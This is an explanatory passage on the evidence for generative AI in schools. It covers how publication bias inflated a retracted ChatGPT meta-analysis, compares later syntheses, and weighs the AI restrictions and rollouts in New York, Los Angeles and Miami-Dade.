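An average of 0.5 SD would still be very large for education, but correcting the arithmetic doesn't remove the weak studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzes the paper, correcting for missing negative results, and finds no evidence that ChatGPT improved students' learning performance, perception of learning or higher-order thinking. This leaves little reason to believe in a large effect, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT has none.

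Plagiarism Today argues that a meta-analysis was premature less than three years after ChatGPT's release, because good research takes time. That seems a bit too strong. The Turkish trial took place in autumn 2023, so a careful reviewer in early 2025 could have found at least one good experiment. But a careful review would have covered far fewer than 51 studies and probably reached a less exciting conclusion.

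Similar papers have continued to appear since the retraction. In August 2026, De Bruyckere discussed another new meta-analysis that reported large effects in *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems*. He had nearly written about an earlier one from a top journal, but then many of its underlying studies turned out to be of doubtful quality.

### How publication bias can create a benefit

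Publication bias occurs when studies with positive results are more likely to be available than studies with null or negative ones. A journal may reject a null result as uninteresting, or the researchers may not bother to write it up.

Suppose 1,000 research teams each test an AI tool that does nothing. Each has 44 students, half with the tool and half without, which gives a standard error of about 0.30 SD. To be statistically significant, a positive result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.59 SD. About 25 of the teams will get one by luck. If journals publish only those 25, their average will be about 0.70 SD:

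average published effect = true effect + standard error × (φ(c) ÷ [1 − Φ(c)])

Here c is the number of standard errors between the true effect and the cut-off, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve beyond it. With a true effect of zero, c is 1.96, the height is 0.058 and the area is 0.025. Dividing the height by the area gives 2.34, and multiplying that by 0.30 gives 0.70.

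The same formula shows what happens with a tool that works, or with larger studies:

| True effect | Students in each study | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 2.5% | 0.70 SD |
| 0.20 SD | 44 | 10% | 0.73 SD |
| 0 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 0.12 SD |
| 0.20 SD | 1,600 | 98% | 0.20 SD |

When studies are small, the average published effect is almost the same whether the tool is useless or has an effect that Kraft would call large. Large studies exaggerate effects much less because they can reach significance without a huge estimated effect.

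Real journals are less strict than this. If they published every significant positive result and one in five of the others, the average for the useless tool would be only 0.06 SD, so publication bias has to be severe to produce a large average by itself. Usually, though, other practices also raise the average. Researchers can measure several outcomes and emphasise the best one, which produces more false positives than the example assumes. They can also compare AI-assisted teaching with no teaching, as in the nursing study.

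O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. This suggests that journals may favor positive findings, but a call for papers doesn't show what editors rejected. The published results provide better evidence. If small studies report much larger benefits than big ones, or if suspiciously many results fall just past the cut-off for statistical significance, some studies with less impressive results are probably missing. Statisticians can use these patterns to estimate the average effect with the missing studies included.

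### What remains after correcting for it

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated an average benefit of 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure.

An effect of 0.196 SD is still good by Kraft's standards for education, and the true average probably lies between zero and 0.323 SD. The average benefit could therefore be worthwhile, and Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI helps. But correcting for missing studies doesn't fix flaws in the included ones. If many of them gave the AI group more teaching, some of the 0.196 SD could come from the extra teaching.

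For a school, the average effect matters less than how much the results vary. Bartoš and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. It runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD, which would put an average student anywhere from about the 6th to the 97th percentile. No real programme is likely to produce either extreme, so much of this spread probably comes from poor studies and mismatched outcomes. The range is too wide for a school to predict how its own students will do.

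Bartoš and colleagues found no subgroup with consistent benefits, so their analysis doesn't show which uses of AI work better. They also found little difference between studies from before and after 2023, which suggests that the problems with this research predate ChatGPT. Wang and Fan had recommended using ChatGPT for four to eight weeks and thought it worked best in problem-based learning, but advice this specific needs much better data than they had.

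O'Neill is now running his own meta-analysis, and his preliminary result is less favourable. Across 44 well-designed experiments, the effects ranged from very helpful to very harmful and averaged roughly zero, according to the Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), a syndicated version of Barshay's article.

The article doesn't give a margin of error, which could be fairly wide because the results vary so much. If the true effects vary with an SD of 0.5, the average of 44 experiments would have a standard error of at least 0.075 SD, even if every experiment were very large. An average of zero would then be compatible with anything from about −0.15 to 0.15 SD, and 0.15 is a respectable gain in a school. O'Neill's result is therefore strong evidence against an average benefit of 0.867 SD, but not against a modest one. It is also compatible with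 Bartoš's estimate, whose range starts at zero.

AI tools could also make a difference to students even if their average effect is zero. If half the tools raised scores by 0.3 SD and half lowered them by 0.3 SD, the average would be zero, but the choice of tool would matter a great deal.

### Whether to average all uses of AI at all

Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, thinks that researchers who average the effects of every use of AI in education are asking the wrong question, even if they do it well. She called the idea of combining them all "crazy". She argues that nobody would try to find the average effect of maths education, because the effect depends on how the teacher teaches. A researcher could more sensibly ask whether lessons on spatial reasoning improve maths skills. Similarly, giving students an app like Khan Academy with some AI in it is very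 different from giving them a general-purpose chatbot like Claude.

A broad average could be useful to a government that had to allow or ban all AI in schools at once, but only if the mix of tools in the studies resembled the mix that students would actually use. There is no reason to expect that it would. If researchers mostly test carefully designed tutors while students mostly paste their homework into ChatGPT, the average effect in the studies is weak evidence of what will happen in schools.

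Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) limit their meta-analysis to generative AI for learning maths, and they plan to update it regularly as new studies appear. The first version covers 15 studies, with an average effect of 0.31 SD. They call this effect small, although it is large on Kraft's scale.

This is a more reasonable subject than "AI in education", and the estimated effect is smaller than Wang and Fan's. Maths alone may still be too broad by Tipton's standard, because the two chatbots in the Turkish trial had clearly different effects on exam scores and an average would describe neither.

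### Whether the same objections apply to the Stanford review

Tipton's objection mostly doesn't apply to the Stanford review, because Walker and colleagues describe the studies in words instead of calculating an average. They discuss using AI to produce work separately from using it to learn, and tools for students separately from tools for teachers. An overall average would make little sense for their 52 papers, because 16 measure results in science and technology and 11 measure social or emotional outcomes. It would mix programming tests with surveys about resilience.

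Susanna Loeb, who took part in the October webinar with O'Neill, Reich and Tipton, said it was still too early for a meta-analysis useful to teachers or school leaders, according to The Hechinger Report. The 39 meta-analyses already published support her caution.

But some of the review's categories are broad too. "Learning support" includes a program that chooses the next Python problem, a chatbot that explains carbon capture, and personal messages that encourage economics students. When Walker and colleagues conclude that learning support has mixed results, Tipton could fair­ly ask which uses they mean. They partly answer this by discussing features such as timing and the order of problems, but they often have only one or two studies for each.

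Summaries in words have another weakness, which averaging was meant to fix. Readers tend to count how many studies found a significant benefit and how many didn't. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD everywhere, and 12 teams each test it on 100 students. Each team has only about a 17% chance of finding a significant gain, so on average two will report that the tutor works and ten will report no significant difference. The evidence will look mixed, or even discouraging, although the tutor worked equally well in every trial. A meta-analysis would probably find the benefit, because the 12 trials together have 1,200 students.

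Small samples may explain some of the disagreement among the Stanford studies, but not all of it, since some experiments found clear harm and others found clear gains. For now, the best compromise may be to combine only trials that test similar tools against similar alternatives. Even the two Hamilton County trials of AI maths tutors would be hard to combine, because one compared a whole program with the usual catch-up sessions and the other tested only what AI added to practice.

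Publication bias could affect the Stanford review as well. Its rules can exclude badly designed studies, but they can't recover good ones that nobody wrote up. The review includes preprints, which helps because researchers can post null results without a journal's acceptance. It also contains many null results and several findings of harm, so its sources are probably less one-sided than those of the 39 meta-analyses. Still, Walker and colleagues don't list publication bias as a limitation, and they should probably discuss it in the next edition.

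Some trials in the review also have problems with their comparison groups. In the Sierra Leone trial, the students with AI also had a different kind of lesson, and in the Chicago laboratory, the students with Learn Your Way studied for longer. Readers can account for these differences when they see each trial's results separately, but not when they see only an average.

### How Harvard's 5,000 studies compare

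Two days after the Stanford update, Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reported on a new Harvard resource with recommendations for using AI at different ages. The resource's main message is that AI's effects on learning can depend on a child's age and the skill the child is developing. This fits Tipton's view that a single answer for all of education isn't much use.

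The large syntheses differ in what they include and in the kind of answer they give:

| Synthesis | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies of ChatGPT | Average gain of 0.867 SD |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses | Average gain of 0.196 SD after correcting for publication bias |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 15 studies of generative AI in maths | Average gain of 0.31 SD |
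| O'Neill's reanalysis | 44 well-designed experiments | Average of roughly zero, with wide variation |
| Walker and colleagues | 52 causal papers | Mixed effects, with no overall average |
| Harvard's resource | About 5,000 studies | Effects depend on age and skill |

Harvard's total of 5,000 studies is nearly a hundred times Stanford's 52, but the two numbers count different things. Stanford also started with a much larger collection and kept 2.4% of it in March and 3.7% in November. If Harvard's studies were of similar quality, about 120 to 185 of them would meet Stanford's standard for causal evidence. The real number could be very different, because a guide to age-appropriate use may reasonably include research that Stanford leaves out. For example, a study of how seven-year-olds learn to write can help a school decide when children should start using a chatbot, even if the study didn't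 test one.

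## What the finding means for decisions in schools

School districts have to set rules on AI before researchers can tell them much about it. In autumn 2026, two of the three largest US districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of AI for a year, while the third, Miami-Dade, was supplying Google's Gemini to its high schools. Miami-Dade began before the Stanford review came out, and nothing in the other two districts' announcements shows that the review influenced them. The research doesn't settle which policy is right, but it suggests that students lose little from a short pause and that a chatbot can harm learning even with a teacher in the room.

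### How many students and teachers use AI

In spring 2026, 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers. RAND's figure for middle and high school students in 2025 was 54%. The surveys covered different age groups, so the rise may not be exactly 16 points, but RAND's repeated surveys also show fast growth. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that the share of students using AI for homework, including college students, rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December.

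Most teenagers don't use the kind of tool that researchers have tested in American classrooms. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo. A quarter said they copy answers from AI unchanged, though 43% use it to check their own answers.

Estimates for teachers vary more. Barnard and colleagues cite a RAND finding that 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI in instructional tasks in 2025. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology estimate of 85% for all teachers in 2024–25. Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026) reports Gallup's more recent figure of 59% for K-12 educators, and 64% of those users said AI freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them.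 The surveys probably define use differently, so a teacher who once asked ChatGPT for a quiz might count as a user in one but not in another.

Teachers' use of AI may have levelled off. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports an EdWeek Research Center finding that it held steady over the past year. In a Gallup survey from early 2026, only 18% of teachers had received any formal guidance on using AI from school administrators (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*).

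### What the three largest districts decided

New York City has placed a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, from its programme for two-year-olds through 8th grade. The official announcement of 2 September, NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), also sets out five small pilots for high schools and bans companion chatbots (which people talk to as they would to a friend) in every grade. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI. They can't use it for grading, according to New York City Public Schools' policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

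Los Angeles went further on the same day by blocking generative AI on all students' district laptops and tablets. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that the change surprised even school board members. The district told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would apply while it reviewed safeguards and how classes use AI.

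Both districts had blocked ChatGPT once before, soon after its release in late 2022, but were reconsidering by the following summer (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). This time, support for restriction is more organised. New York's draft rules in March 2026 would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers, and they drew a strong backlash. In June, 29 city council members called for an immediate pause (Fordham, 2026, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*).

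By May 2025, Miami-Dade had trained more than 1,000 educators and was introducing Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025). WLRN's *AI in schools* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the school board ordered guidelines on how much AI students may use in an assignment. In a February press release, the district made its main announcement of 2026, the smaller addition of free SAT practice exams through Gemini (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026).

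| District | Policy on students' use | Students covered | Connection to the Stanford review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Moratorium through 8th grade, pilots in high schools | Nearly 600,000 under the moratorium, up to 50,000 in pilots | Neither the announcement nor the policy page mentions it |
| Los Angeles | Block on district devices for 2026–27 | About 378,000 | Not among the reasons officials gave Dale |
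| Miami-Dade | Gemini in high schools | More than 105,000 | None possible, since the rollout began in 2025 |

Other people have connected the review to these decisions, but that isn't evidence that district officials used it. Accelerate discusses all three districts and then cites the March review. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, a commentary on Stanford SCALE's website, discusses the two bans alongside Stanford research on tutoring.

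Like Miami-Dade, Utah is expanding access. Google is making Gemini available to every K-12 school in the state from 2026–27, which covers more than 708,000 students and educators, according to Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools*. In Chicago, however, school board candidates have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

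### Why "no good evidence" doesn't mean "no benefit"

Most AI tools have never been through a trial, so the evidence can't support the opening claim of Meltzer's article on the November update, that most of them don't help students learn. The photo caption in the same article is more accurate: many of these tools lack strong evidence that they improve learning.

Suppose a district is considering three maths tutors:

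| Tutor | Evidence | Plausible range for the effect | What the district can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No trial | Unknown | Nobody knows whether it works |
| B | 400 students, estimated gain of 0.02 SD | −0.18 to 0.22 SD | It could help or harm noticeably |
| C | 10,000 students, estimated gain of 0.01 SD | −0.03 to 0.05 SD | Any benefit is probably small |

(The ranges assume that researchers assigned individual students at random.)

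None of the three has good evidence of benefit, but only C has evidence against a worthwhile benefit, so the district can turn it down with some confidence. For A and B, the decision depends on the price, the teaching time they take up and the effect the district would expect without a trial. Since most school programmes have small effects, it seems sensible to expect a small effect from an untested tutor too, even if its marketing promises more.

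People can make the same mistake about harm. The share of middle school students who worried that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December, according to Education Week (2026). Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's youth survey panel, pointed out that students' belief in this harm doesn't prove it is happening. The lack of proof doesn't show that AI is harmless, either.

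### Restricting AI until trials report

The AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition, a New York alliance of teacher, parent and student organisations, wants all AI out of classrooms for two years. The parents' group Schools Beyond Screens campaigned for a moratorium in Los Angeles. Several New York politicians argue that companies should have to show that a product helps before children use it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes accuses the companies of making "big promises of benefits but little evidence to back them up". Mayor Zohran Mamdani also argues that children need to work through hard problems on their own.

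The Turkish trial supports Mamdani's argument, because students who could get answers from a plain chatbot learned less. But those students were in grades 9 to 11, so the review's clearest evidence of harm comes from the age group for which New York still allows some AI. The moratorium also covers grades 6 to 8, where trials of AI tools have found gains or no clear effect on learning. There is almost no trial evidence on children below 6th grade, so the city's case for protecting them rests on general ideas about child development, which may well be right.

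Critics doubt that a ban can work. According to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), AI is now part of so many digital products that it is very difficult to remove. Los Angeles can stop students from using AI on their own phones and laptops only when they sign in with a district profile. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teens who used AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. About four in ten didn't switch, so blocks probably reduce use somewhat. They may work better with younger children, who are less likely to have their own phones.

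A one-year pause is also too short for most trials. New York expects recommendations from an advisory coalition in April 2027, but a large federally funded trial probably wouldn't produce results before 2028. Accelerate's evaluations should arrive sooner, and they cover Quill, one of the tools in New York's pilots. The moratorium won't produce much evidence, because it covers every school through 8th grade and leaves no comparison group in the city.

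Still, students probably lose little from the pause. In the Khanmigo trial, students gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year, and most or all of that gain may have come from ordinary practice exercises that a school can assign without AI.

### Allowing supervised use while researchers gather evidence

Chris Agnew of Stanford's AI Hub told Moon that districts should "lean into educator use" and go slower with students, especially when nobody supervises them. He thinks the most promising use for students is extra practice on a skill they find hard, with the results going to an adult who can step in. His advice on educators drew on the March review. The November update includes the Turkish experiment, in which teachers' use of AI lowered students' motivation, so that advice now looks a little too confident.

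Accelerate's argument is more practical. Schools already use these tools, so researchers should measure what happens there, with comparison groups and real test scores.

Supervision may not be enough to protect students. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot learned less even though they used it during lessons. A teacher can't read 30 students' conversations at once. The design of the tool and the task probably matters more than whether an adult is present.

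The AIM Coalition objects to New York's pilots, partly because the policy lacks metrics for judging the tools. That criticism seems fair, because the selection criteria on the city's policy page include privacy, students doing their own thinking and project-based learning, but not results from trials. The city's software review currently checks only privacy and security, although officials plan to add instructional effectiveness. They are also developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots.

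The pilots could produce useful evidence if more classes apply than the city can accept. Officials could then choose classes by lottery and compare those that got a tool with those that didn't. They shouldn't expect large effects. Fifteen minutes of Quill a week comes to about nine hours over a 36-week school year, and 20 minutes of Edia, the maths tool, comes to 12 hours. Students in the second year of the Khanmigo trial practised for about 11 hours and gained 0.08 SD. To detect a gain that small, the city would have to combine results from many classes, all taking the same test.

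### Whether refusing AI is also an untested choice

In Accelerate's post, Jason Godfrey treats both restricting and adopting AI as decisions that districts are making with hardly any research on which tools work. Common Sense Media warns that blanket bans could take away tools that help some students. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, supports guardrails but wants high school students to get more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools, to prepare them for work. All three make the reasonable point that keeping AI out of schools has consequences too. None of the 52 papers compares schools that ban AI with schools that allow it.

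Teaching without AI has been better tested than teaching with it. Barnard and colleagues point to well-established evidence for personalised instruction, complex problem-solving, good discussions and lasting relationships with teachers, all of which schools can provide without AI. The argument that using AI at school prepares students for work is also weak for now, since none of the 52 papers tests it.

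The case against simply refusing AI is strongest for homework. A take-home essay that made students think in 2021 may now take them two minutes with ChatGPT. If a district blocks AI at school but leaves homework unchanged, students could end up copying AI answers at home and getting no guidance on better ways to use it. Moving more writing and problem-solving into lessons would help regardless of what the district decides about AI.

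### When a publisher adds AI to an established product

Districts can also end up with AI they never chose, because publishers add it to programs that schools already use. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined the public claims of ten companies, including four of the largest publishers. Many promoted their products with research that predated the AI features, and some cited that research on the marketing page for the AI version. Only one company cited an outside evaluator's evidence on how the AI tool itself affected students.

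Older evidence doesn't carry over because the AI can change what students do. Suppose a maths program with short written hints raised scores by 0.10 SD in a 2019 trial, and the publisher then replaced the hints with a chatbot. Students might now understand their mistakes better, or they might ask for the answer and move on. They might also spend longer on each problem and finish fewer, as students with NUMI's tutor did in Tennessee. The 2019 trial can't show whether the new version is better or worse than the old one.

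AI can also interfere with a good curriculum. A reading passage that AI writes on demand may be fine by itself but come at the wrong point in the unit or skip the vocabulary students need next week. If the tool gives the passage straight to students, the teacher has no chance to catch the problem.

Before buying a product, a district should ask whether the study tested the current AI feature, what the comparison group used, and whether students took the final test without AI. Outside reviewers offer little help with these questions. Common Sense Media had rated the learning potential of more than 2,800 education products, but in January 2026 it paused those reviews to focus on AI risks. EdReports found no standard way to compare the instructional quality of AI features.

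### How a school could check AI-assisted feedback

Walker and colleagues recommend that education leaders evaluate each tool against its purpose, in the setting where they plan to use it. In their example, a school that uses AI to help teachers comment on students' work would check whether teachers give more useful feedback in the time they have, and whether students do better on their own later work. They don't spell out a design for this check, but the trials in their update suggest one.

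Suppose ten English teachers each have 60 ninth-graders. The school randomly chooses half the students in each class. For one term, the teachers see an AI-drafted comment on each of those students' essays and can use, edit or ignore it. They comment on the other students' essays as usual. Both groups therefore have the same teachers, assignments and deadlines. The comparison group should get ordinary comments because almost any tool looks good compared with no feedback.

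| Question | What to measure | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Do teachers save time? | Total minutes per essay, including checking the draft | Counting only typing time |
| Is the feedback better? | Ratings by teachers who don't know which comments had AI help | Treating longer comments as better ones |
| Do students learn more? | A new essay three weeks later, without AI or comments | Judging by the revised draft |
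| Are students still motivated? | The same short survey before and after | Surveying them only at the end |

The new essay is the most important part, because a school that looked only at revisions could overestimate how much the comments helped. In the American economics course, AI-assisted comments improved students' revisions without clearly raising their later test scores. If the comments were about using evidence, students should write about a different text that calls for the same skill, by hand or on locked laptops. The markers shouldn't know which group each student was in.

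With 600 students, and earlier grades that predict half the variation in scores, the school could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 SD. If the two groups did equally well, it could rule out a loss of more than about 0.11 SD. Four similar schools could halve both figures by pooling their results. One school can find out whether the tool saves time and whether it seriously harms students' writing, but probably not whether it makes them slightly better writers. The school should decide beforehand what would justify keeping the tool, such as a 20% saving in time with no clear drop in essay scores.

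The AI drafts may also give teachers ideas that they use in their other comments, which would make the tool look less helpful than it is. A school in New York would need to keep AI out of grading and check that the city allows its use for comments.

### Students and outcomes the research barely covers

The youngest children that Walker and colleagues' tables describe as using AI themselves are fifth-graders, in the study of ALEKS practice data. Robinson and colleagues' reading trial, which isn't among the 52 papers, included younger children, but many of them never used the tutor. Agnew says there is very little research on children before kindergarten. Evidence from teenagers may be a poor guide for young children, because a six-year-old who is learning to read has little knowledge to check a chatbot's answer against.

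The tables also give no separate results for students with disabilities. In Common Sense Media's survey, 22% of teens had an individualised education program or a 504 plan, the documents that set out support for American students with disabilities. Of those teens, 44% had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, compared with 34% of teens without a plan. New York sensibly exempts assistive technology from its restrictions. A test without AI can also be the wrong test for these students. If a student with dyslexia will always have software that reads aloud, how well she works with it matters more than how well she works unaided.

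Studies of AI for English learners would need to test both their English and their subject knowledge. Google's *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education* (Valle, 2025) promotes real-time translation and definitions as a benefit for these students, but a student who reads every biology chapter in Spanish might learn more biology and less English. Accelerate's evaluation of Immerse, with students who recently arrived in the US, may provide some early evidence.

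Little research covers AI companions for schoolchildren. A Pew survey found that 12% of teens had used chatbots for advice or emotional support, according to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The two well-being trials in the November update involved university students and lasted six weeks at most. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher who wants stricter rules for high schools, worries about teenagers using chatbots as free therapy. Researchers could encourage a random half of teenagers who already use an AI companion to take a break from it, since they could hardly assign 13-year-olds to use one for months.

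Family income may matter as well. Higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to do the same, according to *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026). That could give richer students an advantage if they use AI to understand their work, or a disadvantage if they mostly copy from it. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows such gaps.

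The Stanford SCALE review found no evidence on whether learning gains last. Districts could help answer this fairly cheaply. If a district randomly chooses which classes use a tool and keeps the list, it can look up the same students' state test scores two years later without running another trial. It would only have to record who used the tool in the meantime.
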